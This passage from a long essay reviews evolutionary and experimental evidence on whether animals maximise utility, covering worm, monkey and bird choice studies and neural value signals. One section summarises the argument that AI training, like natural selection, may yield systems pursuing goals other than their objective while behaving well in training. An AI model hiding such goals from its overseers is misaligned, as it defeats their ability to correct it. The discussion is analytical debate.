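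Now suppose that when the animal's estimate is t, the true advantage of eating is on average a + bt. With a = 0.1 and b = 0.5, eating is worthwhile whenever t is above −0.2, so a pleasure of y = 0.2 produces the right decisions. In general y should be a/b. The pleasure corrects the animal's error in borderline cases, because those are the only ones in which a little more pleasure changes the decision. It doesn't measure how useful the food is, or even how badly the animal misjudges it on average. If the estimates were almost worthless, with b = 0.1, y would have to be 1, and the animal would eat regardless of what it believed. Samuelson and Swinkels give blinking as an example of an act that evolution makes nearly compulsory in this way.

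How much pleasure an animal should get from the same food can depend on its circumstances. An animal deciding whether to hunt may have good information about the dangers, say b = 1, so y should be 0.1. An animal with meat in front of it has to judge whether it can safely skip a meal, which depends on the chance of a famine it may never have seen. If b is only 0.25, y should be 0.4. No single pleasure in eating meat gives both values. But if eating meat has a utility of 0.1 and leaving visible meat uneaten has a utility of −0.3, the hunter acts on a difference of 0.1 and the animal with meat in front of it acts on a difference of 0.4.

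This would explain why people put the cashews away before dinner. They are happiest without cashews in sight, next happiest eating them, and unhappiest looking at them without eating. A utility function over meals alone can't represent such preferences, because they treat "salad" and "salad beside a steak" as different outcomes. Redescribing the outcomes is reasonable if there is a theory of which differences matter, as with the guest who avoids the biggest slice of cake. Samuelson and Swinkels say that an alternative counts if it reliably stimulates the senses, so a sizzling steak counts but one in a freezer doesn't. Their prediction of how much it counts is weaker, because it depends on what our ancestors tended to misjudge, and nobody has measured a and b for them.

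### Utilities that move

So far each outcome has had a fixed utility in given circumstances. Robson and Robalino argue that utility should also change with recent experience, because an animal can distinguish only a limited number of utility levels.

In their threshold model, an animal chooses between two outcomes drawn independently from the same distribution. It has N thresholds and can tell only which two thresholds an outcome lies between. If the outcomes fall in different intervals, it picks the better one. If they fall in the same interval, it guesses and is wrong half the time. With one threshold that a share ξ of outcomes fall below, the chance of an error is

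½ξ² + ½(1 − ξ)².

This is smallest when ξ = ½, so the threshold should sit at the median, where the error rate is 25 per cent. With N thresholds, the best arrangement spaces them evenly in probability. Each of the N + 1 intervals then catches both outcomes with probability 1/(N + 1)², and the error rate is

½ × (N + 1) × 1/(N + 1)² = 1/(2(N + 1)).

Nine thresholds at the deciles give an error rate of 5 per cent. The utility of an outcome is the number of thresholds it passes. With very many thresholds, this becomes the outcome's percentile rank among those the animal usually meets.

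Suppose a crow's daily haul is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 berries, and its thresholds lie at 10, 20 and so on up to 90. In a bad year the haul falls to between 0 and 20, so only the threshold at 10 is useful and the error rate rises to 25 per cent. If the thresholds move to 2, 4 and so on up to 18, the error rate returns to 5 per cent. A haul of 15 berries then passes seven thresholds instead of one.

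Whenever an outcome lands in an interval, the thresholds at both ends move inwards by a small step, so intervals shrink where outcomes are common. If the steps are small enough, the thresholds end up very close to the best positions for any fixed distribution of outcomes, even if the animal knows nothing about that distribution. The model counts all errors equally, although an animal loses more by missing 50 berries than by missing one. Robson and Robalino chose this criterion because it is easier to analyse than maximising fitness.

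If this is right, a utility function fitted to a crow's choices in a good year will mispredict its mistakes in a bad one. It may also mispredict the crow's preferences between gambles. If the crow used the same thresholds to weigh up gambles, it would prefer an even chance of 40 berries or none to 12 berries for certain in the good year, but would prefer the 12 berries in the bad one. We can recover a stable description by adding recent experience to the function, though the rule for moving the thresholds limits how we may do so. The way utility adapts and the preference for more berries over fewer remain fixed.

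The model also predicts that agents will like improvement. When hauls keep rising, the thresholds lag behind, so outcomes tend to land in the higher intervals. If each of the ten intervals contains one percentage point more of the outcomes than the interval below it, the average outcome passes 5.3 thresholds, compared with 4.5 when hauls are steady. Robson and Robalino connect this with wages that rise with length of service even where employers have little training cost to recoup, as with airline pilots who learned to fly in the military. Their explanation assumes that workers correctly foresee how their utility will adapt.

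Robson and Samuelson reach nearly the opposite conclusion about foresight. They start from a finding that students in Michigan expected people in Los Angeles to be more satisfied with life, although students in both places reported similar satisfaction. In their model, utility has upper and lower limits and the animal confuses options whose utilities are close, so the steep part of the function should move to where the next decisions will fall. But an animal that foresaw this adjustment would have distorted incentives at the start, so it does better if it decides using a different utility from the one it later experiences. The two models make different assumptions and could each be right about some choices. The findings about life satisfaction and pilots' pay are weak evidence for either model, since both have other explanations.

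### Simpler ways to choose

Vromen, a philosopher of economics, thinks that Robson's argument compares an animal that has a utility function with the wrong alternative, an automaton whose genes fix its choices. He sees no evidence that our ancestors ever competed with such automata. He proposes a third type of animal, which has a collection of evolved rules for particular problems. Specific cues trigger each rule, and a rule may itself be conditional ("in circumstances A do X, in circumstances B do Y"), so the animal can be flexible without comparing everything on one scale. Psychologists such as Gerd Gigerenzer call such rules fast and frugal heuristics. They save time and calculation, and they work well in situations like those in which they evolved.

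Vromen also doubts that early animals could have followed Robson's rule, since keeping a running total takes memory. He suggests a less demanding rule, in which the animal stays with an option if the last result felt good enough and otherwise switches. This rule isn't optimal. If two offspring feel good enough in Robson and Robalino's example and one doesn't, the animal leaves A after a third of its tries and B after two thirds, so it never stops switching and spends a third of its time on B, the worse option. The rule still relies on a felt quantity and a threshold, so an animal that followed it would have part of the mechanism of utility without maximising anything.

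Vromen also criticises a calculation that Robson published in 2002. An animal that ranks 100 bundles of goods by utility needs 100 numbers, while one with a separate instruction for every pair needs 4,950. Vromen asks why inborn behaviour should work pair by pair, and points out that comparing utilities takes effort each time the animal chooses. Both points are fair. Utility reduces what the animal must store only if the alternative is a list of pairs, and the evolved rules are not lists of pairs.

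Vromen's objection to Robson's second result matters most for the difference between idealisation and mechanism. In that result, successful choices reveal a certain utility function. An animal whose genes fixed all its behaviour could make the same choices, so the result can't show that anything inside the animal computes utility. Robson concedes this when he calls the function implicit "in a revealed preference sense". His first result describes a mechanism, but shows only that it would work. Whether selection favoured that mechanism over a set of special rules depends on how often our ancestors met really new problems, which neither Robson's models nor Vromen's criticisms establish.

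The philosopher Kim Sterelny raised a similar doubt in 2003. Spurrett (2018), in *The Descent of Preferences*, reports his argument and replies to it. Other organisms often gain by deceiving an animal, as a cuckoo does when its egg resembles its host's, so an animal benefits from building a careful picture of the outside world. The parts of one body don't gain by deceiving each other in this way. Signals of hunger and thirst should therefore be reliable, and a fixed ranking of drives may be all that most animals need. Sea slugs, for example, eat almost anything, but while laying eggs they release a hormone that suppresses feeding, so they don't eat their own eggs and don't have to represent them as bad food.

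Spurrett answers that signals inside the body can be ambiguous even when they are honest. Artificial sweeteners trigger receptors for sugar, and the response of salt receptors depends on how much sodium is already in the body. His better argument is that a fixed ranking prevents trade-offs. If hunger always outranks thirst, a parched crow will choose a crumb over a long drink. To avoid this, the crow has to weigh food against water, time, rest and the risk of meeting a hawk. Spurrett thinks the common measure for these must be more abstract than calories, because calories aren't always what the animal is short of. He also notes that an animal with separate modes, such as feeding and fleeing, still has to decide when to switch between them.

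He expects preferences to evolve when the same muscles have several competing uses, when simple cues don't reveal the best action, and when the extra machinery brings a net benefit, but he doesn't claim that they are the only solution. On this view, an animal may weigh its foods finely against each other yet flee from a hawk by reflex. As he acknowledges, his disagreement with Sterelny is also smaller than it looks, because a drive that registers the urgency of a need already does much of what he means by a preference.

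### Fitness and human goals

All of these accounts imply that an animal will want things that used to lead to offspring. Sterelny, in *From fitness to utility*, gives the example of !Kung women, who traditionally lived by foraging in southern Africa. They plan to have well-fed and well-behaved children rather than as many surviving grandchildren as possible, but success in this tends to go with fitness. Models that treat people as maximising fitness have explained a good deal about small traditional societies, including the spacing of births. Researchers rarely use them to explain life in large modern ones, except perhaps the choice of a mate.

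Contraception is the clearest case of evolved preferences diverging from reproductive success. Samuelson and Swinkels point out that mutations can easily strengthen a sexual urge, but could hardly produce an animal that knows a random sexual encounter has about a 2 per cent chance of leading to a birth. Our ancestors inherited the urge, and births followed without anyone having to aim for them. People with contraceptives can satisfy the same urge without having children. Rayo and Robson cite the fall in fertility as incomes rose as evidence that people now readily give up expected offspring for other things. Some parents may have fewer children to give each a better start, which could in principle leave them with more descendants, but this can't explain why people who could raise children choose to have none.

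Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that advanced AI is likely to cause human extinction, compare AI training to natural selection, including in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Selection favoured only reproductive success but produced creatures who want many other things. The difference became obvious only when those creatures had the technology to get what they wanted in new ways. Yudkowsky and Soares infer that an AI system trained on an objective may also end up pursuing something else, and that good behaviour in training may hide this.

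Jacob Cannell replied in *Evolution Solved Alignment* (2023) that there are now billions of humans, so the process has been a great success by the measure of copied genes. But this shows only that human desires have promoted reproduction up to now, not that people want to spread their genes. Soares had drawn that distinction a year earlier in *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*. He imagined being offered a calculating module that would replace his enjoyment of scenery and art and serve his fitness better. He would refuse the offer, which a true fitness maximiser would accept.

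Quintin Pope, another critic, argued in 2023 that the analogy compares the wrong processes. Selection acts on genes, which set up a brain that learns from experience, whereas engineers adjust the trained network itself. People who use contraceptives also grew up in the modern world, so they are unlike a system that meets unfamiliar conditions after its training. These differences make human evolution a poor guide to how often, or how badly, training will go wrong. They don't affect the weaker claim that a process can select for one thing and produce agents that want another.

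In the economists' models, animals want food and sex for their own sake partly because they can't know how these affect reproduction. That reason doesn't apply to an AI system that can read a description of its training objective. But people who learn how natural selection works seldom try to have as many children as they can, so knowing what a process selected for evidently isn't enough to make an agent want it.

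## Do animals choose as if they maximised one quantity?

Some animals, including a worm with 302 neurons, choose consistently enough to pass economists' tests of utility maximisation. Others prefer A to B and B to C but C to A, or change their preference between two options when an irrelevant third is added. Biologists have replied that such choices can still maximise an animal's food or offspring, which makes it harder to say what would count as a failure to maximise.

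### A worm on a budget

*Caenorhabditis elegans* is a tiny nematode worm that eats bacteria. *The nematode worm C. elegans chooses between bacterial foods* (Katzen, Chung and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which a vacuum clamp held one worm at a time where two streams of liquid met, leaving its head free to swing between them. One stream carried bacteria on which worms grow fast, and the other carried bacteria on which they grow a little more slowly. A worm swallows by contracting its throat, which is called pumping, and the researchers assumed that each pump takes in the same volume of liquid. The worm can therefore spend pumps like money in either stream, and a pump buys more bacteria where they are denser. If a pump takes in d bacteria, the price of one bacterium is 1/d pumps.

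The researchers tested 203 worms for 12 minutes each, using seven pairs of densities. About half the worms had spent the previous day with both foods. The worms used a larger share of their pumps on the better food when it was relatively dense, and those with experience of both foods favoured it more strongly. But when the better food was dilute enough, even the experienced worms used most of their pumps on the worse food. The average choices satisfied GARP in both groups, and a utility function that economists often use for human consumers fitted these choices well.

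This is weaker evidence of consistency than it sounds. Each worm faced only one pair of densities, so no worm could contradict itself, and the consistency was found only in the average choices of groups of 6 to 28 worms. Random choosers would also have passed this test 87 per cent of the time. Katzen and colleagues therefore fitted a curve to the worms' choices and used it to predict their choices on 11 other budgets, a test that random choosers pass only 6 per cent of the time. The predicted choices passed at least 98 per cent of the time, but no worm made those choices, and the shape of the curve almost guaranteed the result.

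### Passing the test by steering

The curve shows the share of a worm's pumps that go to the better food at each relative density. Katzen and colleagues prove that if this share never falls as the better food becomes relatively denser, the worm's choices can't violate GARP.

Suppose the better food has a density of 1 and the worse food a density of 3 in one test, and the densities swap in another. A worm that spends a share f of its pumps on the better food in the first test eats f units of it and 3(1 − f) units of the worse food. In the second test, the same meal would take a fraction

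f/3 + 3(1 − f)

of its pumps. This is less than 1 only if f is more than 3/4. By the same reasoning, the worm could have eaten its second meal in the first test with pumps to spare only if it spent less than 1/4 of its pumps on the better food in the second. To contradict itself, it would have to spend over three quarters of its pumps on the better food when that food is scarce and under a quarter when it is plentiful.

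A worm that ignored the food and swung its head evenly from side to side would therefore satisfy GARP, as would a shopper who always spends half her money on apples. Real worms also respond to food density and experience, but GARP doesn't require those responses.

Their response also seems to be simple. Worms pump at nearly the same rate in both foods, so their diet depends on how long the head stays in each stream. A crawling worm bends its head from side to side, and bends further towards the side where an attractive smell or taste is getting stronger. Katzen and colleagues propose that some sensory neurons cut short a bend into the worse food while others prolong a bend into the better one. If these effects grow steadily with the relative density of the better food, so will the share of pumps that occur in it, and the worm will pass GARP.

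Such a circuit needs to register only whether conditions improve or worsen as the head moves. It doesn't have to assign a number to each possible mixture of foods or search for the best one. The proposal is untested, and the one type of sensory neuron the researchers recorded from did not track utility. But even as a hypothetical design, it shows that we can't infer from consistent choices that an animal computes a utility.

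The choices also don't show what the worm is maximising, if anything. The worms' daily growth rates are 0.50 on the better food and 0.43 on the worse, so a worm that maximised growth would eat only the better food unless the other was at least 16 per cent denser, and would then switch completely. A worm that maximised the total amount it ate would always choose the denser stream. Most of the worms ate a mixture instead. They may benefit from variety, or from being ready if something better appears on the other side. They may also have trouble keeping their heads still, in which case the fitted utility function partly describes how well they control their heads. That can't be the whole explanation, because the experienced worms came close to eating only the better food at one pair of densities.

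*C. elegans food choice exhibits effort discounting-like behavior* (2025) gives another example of a simple process that fits an economic model. Worms devalued food that was hard to eat, as models of effort predict, plausibly because they leave patches of different foods at different rates. The worms are less consistent when choosing between smells. Their preferences are mostly transitive, but there are many exceptions, which *Irrational behavior in C. elegans arises from asymmetric modulatory effects* (Iwanir, Ruach and colleagues, 2019) traces to processes within single sensory neurons.

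### Fish, monkeys and people

Dechaume-Moncharmont, Freychet and colleagues (2013), in *Female mate choice in convict cichlids is transitive*, showed 40 female fish three males each, two at a time, and counted the male a female spent longer beside as her choice. The choices of 36 females were transitive. If the females had chosen at random, we would expect 30, because random choices among three options are transitive three quarters of the time. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but a test with only three males is easy to pass.

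In 2017 Alexandre Pastor-Bernier, Charles Plott and Wolfram Schultz published a study of macaques choosing between bundles of two drinks. Pastor-Bernier, Stasiak and Schultz (2019) describe the method, which they used with two males, in *Orbitofrontal signals for two-component choice options comply with indifference curves*. The monkey chooses between a fixed bundle and one that the researchers vary. If it picks each about half the time, it values the two equally, and many such pairs form an indifference curve. The curves then predict its choices between new bundles. *Comparing utility functions between risky and riskless choice in rhesus monkeys* cites this work as evidence of well-ordered preferences.

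The monkey experiments are better evidence for utility as an idealisation than the worm experiment, because the same animal chooses many times and can contradict itself. But two well-trained monkeys are a small sample, and "half the time" means the monkey often chooses differently between the same two bundles. The utility function predicts how often the monkey will choose each bundle, not which one it will choose on a given trial. *Experimentally Revealed Stochastic Preferences for Multicomponent Choice Options* uses the same design with people, who drank milkshakes that varied in fat and sugar, and also describes their preferences as probabilities.

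Choices between gambles are harder to explain as maximisation. In *Risky choice*, three rhesus monkeys made thousands of choices that tested the independence axiom, which people violate in Allais's problem. The monkeys seldom reversed a preference outright, but the strength of their preferences often shifted in ways that the axiom forbids. Expected utility predicted their choices less well than a model in which monkeys give distorted weights to probabilities. A monkey that fits this model could still be maximising one quantity, but that quantity would not be expected utility.

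People are also roughly consistent. In *Who Is (More) Rational?* (2014), the economist Syngjoo Choi and colleagues gave 1,182 Dutch adults 25 budgets to divide between two accounts, only one of which would pay out. The average score on the efficiency index was about 0.88 out of 1. *A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent* applies the test to moral judgements. It describes 21 dilemmas in which a person could violate GARP up to 152 times, and concludes that people's judgements are coherent.

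### Bees, jays and starlings

In 1994 Sharoni Shafir reported that honeybees have intransitive preferences among artificial flowers. According to *Contextuality in Collective Intelligence*, the flowers ranged from short ones with a weak sugar solution to long ones with a strong one. Katzen and colleagues list Shafir's paper among examples of transitive choice, but its title begins *Intransitivity of preferences in honey bees*.

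Shafir took the results as support for the idea that bees compare flowers with each other instead of giving each one a value. Such comparisons could produce a cycle. Label the flowers A to D, from shortest and least sweet to longest and sweetest, and suppose a bee picks the shorter flower unless the other is much sweeter. It will choose A over B, B over C and C over D, because neighbouring flowers differ little in sweetness. But it will choose D over A, because that difference is large. This simple rule produces choices that no set of four values can fit.

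In 2001, Thomas Waite found intransitive preferences in grey jays, which store food for later. He also found that their past options affected their choices. Some jays first made 25 choices between a tube with one raisin and a tube with three, with the raisins 0.5 metres inside. Others made 25 choices between two tubes with one raisin each. All the jays then chose between one raisin 0.3 metres inside a tube and three raisins 0.7 metres inside, where a jay may feel less safe. The jays that had seen only single raisins were more willing to go deeper for three.

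*State-Dependent Decisions Cause Apparent Violations of Rationality in Animal Choice* offers a simpler explanation than a bias in how jays compare options. The first group had already collected about 62 raisins each and the second about 25, so the second group had more to gain from extra food. Suppose, for illustration, that a jay's fitness is the square root of the number of raisins it has stored. For a jay with 25, taking three raisins instead of one adds

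√28 − √26 = 0.19,

and for a jay with 62 it adds

√65 − √63 = 0.13.

If the extra danger of the deep tube lowers utility by 0.16, the poorer jay should go in and the richer one should not. Both then maximise the same function, and they choose differently because they start with different stores.

We don't know whether this is why the jays differed, but researchers could easily test the explanation by giving both groups the same amount of food. The same paper reports experiments in which an inferior third option affected starlings' choices when the birds' energy reserves differed between conditions, but not when the researchers removed that difference.

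Hunger can affect choices long after it has passed. *Testing cognitive models of decision-making* reviews experiments in which animals learn about one food source when hungry and another when not. Starlings, fish and grasshoppers tend to prefer the source they met when they were in greater need. According to *Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning*, the animals in one such experiment kept this preference whether or not they were hungry when they chose. Effort has a similar effect. *Modeling the Violation of Reward Maximization and Invariance in Reinforcement Schedules* describes starlings that had learned to make 16 short flights for food after one signal and four for the same food after another. When they could choose between the signals, they preferred the one that had required 16 flights.

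The likely reason is that a bird remembers how much a food helped it at the time. A hungry bird benefits more from a meal, so it remembers the source as better. This does no harm when the two sources are equally good, but if the one it met when hungry were slightly worse, the bird could choose the poorer meal. A utility function that depends only on the food can't explain the preference, but one that also depends on the bird's condition during learning can. Unlike Dewey's construction, this function predicts which source new birds will prefer.

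### When a cycle is the best policy

An animal may be able to predict what it will find next from its present options. Several models use this assumption, and in them the best choices are inconsistent. Houston, McNamara and Steer (2007), in *Violations of transitivity under fitness maximization*, show that an option can affect a choice by protecting the animal against a run of bad luck. For example, a crow might risk searching for a rich food if a reliable one will still be available when the search fails.

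McNamara, Trimmer and Houston (2014) reach a similar result in *Natural selection can favour 'irrational' behaviour* for an animal that maximises its long-term rate of food intake. Options in their model can disappear and reappear, and the animal can do best by choosing A over B, B over C and C over A. This requires at least one option to take a different amount of time to handle from the others, according to the University of Bristol's *Inconsistent preferences can be preferred by natural selection*.

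A simpler case shows how this can happen. Suppose a crow on a beach finds some of the items below. It keeps whatever it has started to eat, has plenty of time, and wants as much food as possible.

| Item | Food value | Minutes to eat | Minutes until it is gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fish | 10 | 6 | 3 |
| Crab | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Mussel | 3 | 2 | 5 |

- If it finds the fish and the crab, it can have only one, because the other will be gone by the time it finishes. It should take the fish and get 10 instead of 6.
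- If it finds the crab and the mussel, it should take the crab first. The mussel will still be there after four minutes, so it gets 9. If it started with the mussel, it would lose the crab and get only 3.
- If it finds the mussel and the fish, it should take the mussel first and then the fish, for a total of 13. If it started with the fish, it would lose the mussel and get only 10.

An observer who recorded only the crow's first choice would see it prefer fish to crab, crab to mussel, and mussel to fish. No set of numbers assigned to the three items can represent this cycle, even though the crow is maximising food every time.

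The crow also appears to let an irrelevant option affect its choice. When it finds only the crab and the mussel, it starts with the crab. If the fish is there too, its best plan is the mussel followed by the fish, so it starts with the mussel. This violates regularity, the principle that adding an option should never make an animal more likely to choose one of the others. In *Optimal behaviour can violate the principle of regularity*, Trimmer (2013) shows that optimal behaviour can also violate regularity when the best choice depends on the animal's state. Trimmer told BioEd Online (*Why irrational choices can be rational*) that people who saw such behaviour in the past had assumed it wasn't optimal.

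### A rescue with a cost

These models keep the utility description by changing what the utility function ranges over. The crow on the beach has no utility function over fish, crab and mussel, but it has one over whole sequences of meals. Dewey's construction shows that for any behaviour, some utility function over sequences fits it. If a biologist explained every cycle by supposing that the animal expected its options to change in whatever way would make the cycle optimal, the utility description would not rule out any pattern of choices.

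The crow example avoids this because we fixed the goal in advance and can measure the times. The model also predicts when the cycle will disappear. If the tide were slower and the fish remained for ten minutes, the crow could eat the crab first and still get the fish, for a total of 16. It would then choose crab over fish, crab over mussel and mussel over fish, which is a consistent ranking. If the crow still chose in a circle, that would be evidence against the model.

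The same test could distinguish between two explanations of the honeybees' circular choices. How long each flower lasts should matter if the bees are planning for what comes next, but not if they are ignoring small differences in sweetness. McNamara and colleagues show that a cycle could be optimal, but to establish that the bees' cycle was, we would need to know what they could expect to find after each choice.

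An explanation is harder to refute when it appeals to an environment the animal is no longer in. Vasconcelos, Monteiro and Kacelnik (2015), in *Irrational choice and the value of information*, gave starlings a choice between two sources of delayed food. One source gave food less often but signalled beforehand whether food was coming. The birds couldn't use the information, yet they preferred this source and got less food as a result. The researchers argue that this preference would be useful in the wild, because a predator that knows its prey has escaped can stop chasing it and look for something else. They conclude that the birds' mistake supports the view that selection favours optimal behaviour.

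The mistake alone would be weak evidence for that conclusion, but the experiment also tested the explanation. If the explanation is right, information is useful only when it comes early enough to save time. As this predicts, the starlings strongly preferred the poorer source when the information came straight after their choice, but not when it came just before the food. However, this only helps explain why starlings have the preference. A biologist who assumed that the caged birds were maximising food would still have predicted their choices wrongly.

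Houston, McNamara and Steer (2007), in *Do we expect natural selection to produce rational behaviour?*, allow that sometimes an animal follows a rule that works well overall but has a bad side effect, and sometimes the researcher is wrong about which behaviour is best. Martens and Huneman (2017) add that some situations may have no adaptive solution at all. These possibilities are reasonable, but each needs its own evidence. The bias studied in *Factors Modulating the Occurrence of the Selective-Value Effect in Tufted Capuchin Monkeys* (2025) varied greatly between individual monkeys. The paper notes that selection "does not operate under principles of coherence" and suggests that apparently irrational choices can be adaptive, but it leaves open how much the bias affects the monkeys' fitness and whether it occurs in the wild.

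## Does the brain compute a utility that drives choice?

On the mechanism reading, an animal's brain must contain a signal that tracks the value of different goods, appears before the choice and changes the choice when researchers alter the signal. Experiments on monkeys choosing between juices come close to meeting all three conditions. It is much less clear whether brains use such a signal for most choices, or whether they measure food, safety and rest on one scale.

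### Neurons that follow the value of a drink

Much of the evidence comes from the orbitofrontal cortex, an area just above the eyes. In *Neurons in Orbitofrontal Cortex Encode Economic Value*, Padoa-Schioppa and Assad (2006) recorded from neurons in this area while monkeys chose between two juices. By varying the amounts offered, they worked out each monkey's exchange rate between the juices. In one session, a drop of the preferred juice was worth 4.1 drops of the other, so the monkey would choose one drop of it over three of the other juice but not over six.

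The exchange rate makes it possible to separate value from amount and taste. A neuron that responds to amount should fire much more for four drops of the second juice than for one drop of the first, whereas a neuron that responds to value should fire about equally for both. Of 931 neurons, 505 (54 per cent) responded differently to different offers. Fewer than 5 per cent responded to the side of the screen a juice was on or the direction in which the monkey moved its eyes.

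*Orbitofrontal Cortex and the Computation of Subjective Value* (Padoa-Schioppa and Cai, 2011) describes three groups of neurons. One encodes the value of a particular juice on offer, another encodes the value of the juice the monkey chooses, and the third encodes which juice it chooses. Only the first group could drive the choice, because the other two encode its result. A neuron in the first group that encodes the value of apple juice responds the same way whether the alternative is grape juice or water. *Theory Change in Cognitive Neurobiology* (2025) describes neurons whose response to a smell weakens once the animal has drunk its fill of the matching juice. Since the juice hasn't changed, these neurons must be responding to something about the animal's current wants.

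### Dopamine and the shape of a utility function

Dopamine neurons in the midbrain respond to the difference between the reward an animal receives and the reward it expected. In *Dopamine Reward Prediction Error Responses Reflect Marginal Utility*, Stauffer, Lak and Schultz (2014) measured two monkeys' von Neumann–Morgenstern utility for juice from their choices, then tested whether the dopamine responses follow that utility or the volume of juice.

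They gave 0.1 ml of juice a utility of 0 and 1.2 ml a utility of 1, then offered an even chance of either amount against various sure amounts. On one day a monkey was indifferent when the sure amount was 0.76 ml, so

u(0.76) = 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5.

An even chance of 0.1 or 0.76 ml then identifies the amount with a utility of 0.25, and an even chance of 0.76 or 1.2 ml the amount with a utility of 0.75. Further gambles fill in the curve. The curve was steepest in the middle for both monkeys, which means they sought risk when the rewards were small and avoided it when they were large. The curves also predicted how the monkeys valued 12 gambles that the researchers hadn't used to construct them.

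The researchers then recorded from 83 dopamine neurons while the monkeys received the outcomes of three even gambles: 0.1 or 0.4 ml, 0.5 or 0.8 ml, and 0.9 or 1.2 ml. The larger outcome was always 0.15 ml more than the gamble's average, but the response to it was about twice as strong in the middle gamble, where the utility curve is steepest and an extra 0.15 ml adds the most utility. If the response depended only on volume, it would have been equal in all three gambles.

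When juice arrived without warning, the responses of another 37 neurons rose with the amount much as each monkey's utility curve did, with correlations of 0.94 and 0.97. Any two rising curves tend to correlate strongly, so the gambles are better evidence. Responses to outcomes that were worse than expected showed no clear relation to utility across the neurons as a whole. Stauffer and colleagues suggest that this may be because dopamine neurons already fire slowly and can't slow down much further.

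The monkeys had no choice to make during these recordings, and the responses to the outcomes came after the juice, so these responses can't have driven the choices that revealed the utilities, but they could have taught the monkeys what to prefer. When the researchers trained a simulated learner on one monkey's dopamine responses, it learned to value an even chance of 0.1 or 1.2 ml above an even chance of 0.5 or 0.8 ml, as the monkey did, although both gambles average 0.65 ml. *A dopamine mechanism for reward maximization* (2024) treats this teaching signal as the key component of a mechanism for maximising reward. But Stauffer and colleagues acknowledge that their data can't show that utilities originate in dopamine neurons.

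### Changing the signal

In 2020 Padoa-Schioppa's laboratory at WashU Medicine tested whether changing activity in the orbitofrontal cortex changes which of two juices monkeys choose. Some neurons there track the value of one juice and some the other, and an electrode stimulates both kinds, so the effects might cancel out. The researchers got around this by using the neurons' adaptation to the values on offer. According to *Optimal coding and neuronal adaptation in economic decisions* (2017), a neuron's firing rate rises linearly with the value of its juice, but less steeply when the range of values is wider.

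For example, suppose the neurons for each juice fire up to 20 extra times a second. If offers of juice A are worth up to 10 units and offers of juice B up to 5, each extra spike a second represents 0.5 units of value for A but 0.25 for B. A current that adds four spikes a second to both groups should therefore raise the apparent value of A by 2 units and that of B by 1, making the monkey more likely to choose A.

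The researchers ran 96 sessions with two monkeys, applying a weak current of 50 microamps in some trials. The current tended to shift choices towards the juice with the wider range of values. Across sessions, the correlation between the difference in range and the size of the shift was about 0.34, so the difference in range explained only about 12 per cent of the variation. But in 33 pairs of consecutive sessions, the researchers kept the juices and the electrode position the same and changed only the ranges. The shift usually changed in the predicted direction, so a fixed effect of the electrode on one juice can't explain the result. A stronger current interfered with the decision and made choices more variable.

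In a later experiment, reported in *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices* (2022), weak stimulation disrupted the comparison of the two juices without changing the value of either. An earlier result fits less well with the idea that the neurons for each juice drive the choice. If they do, random increases in their firing should tip close decisions, but Padoa-Schioppa (2013), in *Neuronal origins of choice variability in economic decisions*, found to his surprise that choices between almost equally valued options did not reflect such fluctuations. This may be because the decision depends on so many neurons that the noise in any one of them hardly matters.

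### Signals that look like value

In *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, Hayden and Niv (2021) argue that the brain may not compute values in many of the experiments that seem to reveal them. A value, in their sense, is a single number for an item's worth, on a scale that applies to goods of every kind. They accept that the brain can calculate such numbers when it needs to, but doubt that it normally chooses this way.

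Part of their case is that other signals rise and fall with value. An animal pays more attention to a better option, prepares to move towards it and acts with more vigour, so a neuron involved in any of these would appear to encode value. A cue that predicts a large penalty can separate value from attention, because it is low in value but hard to ignore. In 2012 Marvin Leathers and Carl Olson used such cues to test neurons in the monkey parietal cortex that fire more before eye movements that lead to large rewards. The neurons also fired strongly when an eye movement was likely to bring a large penalty, which suggests that they encode how much a cue matters to the monkey rather than how good it is.

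Some of the experiments above deal with these alternatives better than others. The juice neurons rarely responded to the direction of the monkey's eye movement, so most of them weren't encoding the coming action. The monkeys in the dopamine experiment licked longer when they expected a better gamble, which could be a sign of vigour. But vigour should be greatest for the gamble with the most juice, and the dopamine response was greatest for the middle one. Attention is harder to exclude for the juice neurons, although it isn't obvious why stimulation would direct attention to the juice with the wider range of values.

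Researchers also have to infer value from choices, and choices reflect other things, such as a tendency to press the same button again. They could treat this tendency as extra value for repeating a choice. But Hayden and Niv object that if value can depend on recent events in any way, it explains nothing that those events don't already explain. Refitting a utility function after every surprise raises the same problem.

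Different ways of measuring value also give different answers. In experiments by the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic, people often chose a gamble with a likely small prize over one with an unlikely large prize, yet put a higher price on the second. If the brain stored one number for each gamble and used it for both tasks, the choices and prices should agree. Lichtenstein and Slovic concluded that people construct their preferences when asked for them.

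### Learning what to do without storing values

An animal can learn to choose well by adjusting its tendencies to act, without storing what each action is worth. AI researchers call the standard algorithms for this policy gradient methods. Suppose a crow can fish in pool A, which gives two fish, or pool B, which gives one. It has a weight for each pool, and the difference between the weights, d, sets the probability of choosing A:

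P(A) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵈ).

At first d is 0 and the crow picks each pool half the time. After each visit, it moves d towards the pool it has just used, in proportion to the number of fish it caught and to how unlikely it was to choose that pool. With a suitable step size, a first visit to A raises d by 0.8 and a first visit to B lowers it by 0.4. On average, the first visit raises d by 0.5 × 0.8 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, and over many visits the crow comes to choose A nearly every time. The final weights lead the crow to A but don't record how many fish A gives, so they could be the same if A gave twenty fish instead of two.

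Sripada (2026), in *The case for value as a common currency in decision-making*, gives two replies. The first is that the learned weights convey information about value, because they identify the policy that maximises it. This is weak, since a crow can follow the best policy without having a number for how good each pool is. The second, better reply is that to adjust its weights, the crow has to add up everything that followed its choice, including the fish, the effort and perhaps a fright from a hawk. That total is a value on a common scale, even though the crow uses it only while learning. Hayden and Niv partly anticipate this, accepting that reinforcement learning models presuppose a common measure of reward in this sense.

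If Sripada is right, utility can be a mechanism in two ways. It may be present at the moment of choice, or it may shape the habits that later produce the choice. Miller, Botvinick and colleagues (2022), in *Value representations in the rodent orbitofrontal cortex drive learning, not choice*, favour the second for the rat orbitofrontal cortex. If they are right, interfering with the value signal there should change the rat's later choices.

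The two kinds of learner should also behave differently when familiar options appear in new combinations. Suppose the crow has separately learned to prefer pool C, which gives four fish, to pool D, which gives three. If it then has to choose between D and pool A, which gives two, it will go to D if it has stored values. If it has only weights, it will probably go to A, because it has learned to approach A and avoid D.

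### Comparing without valuing

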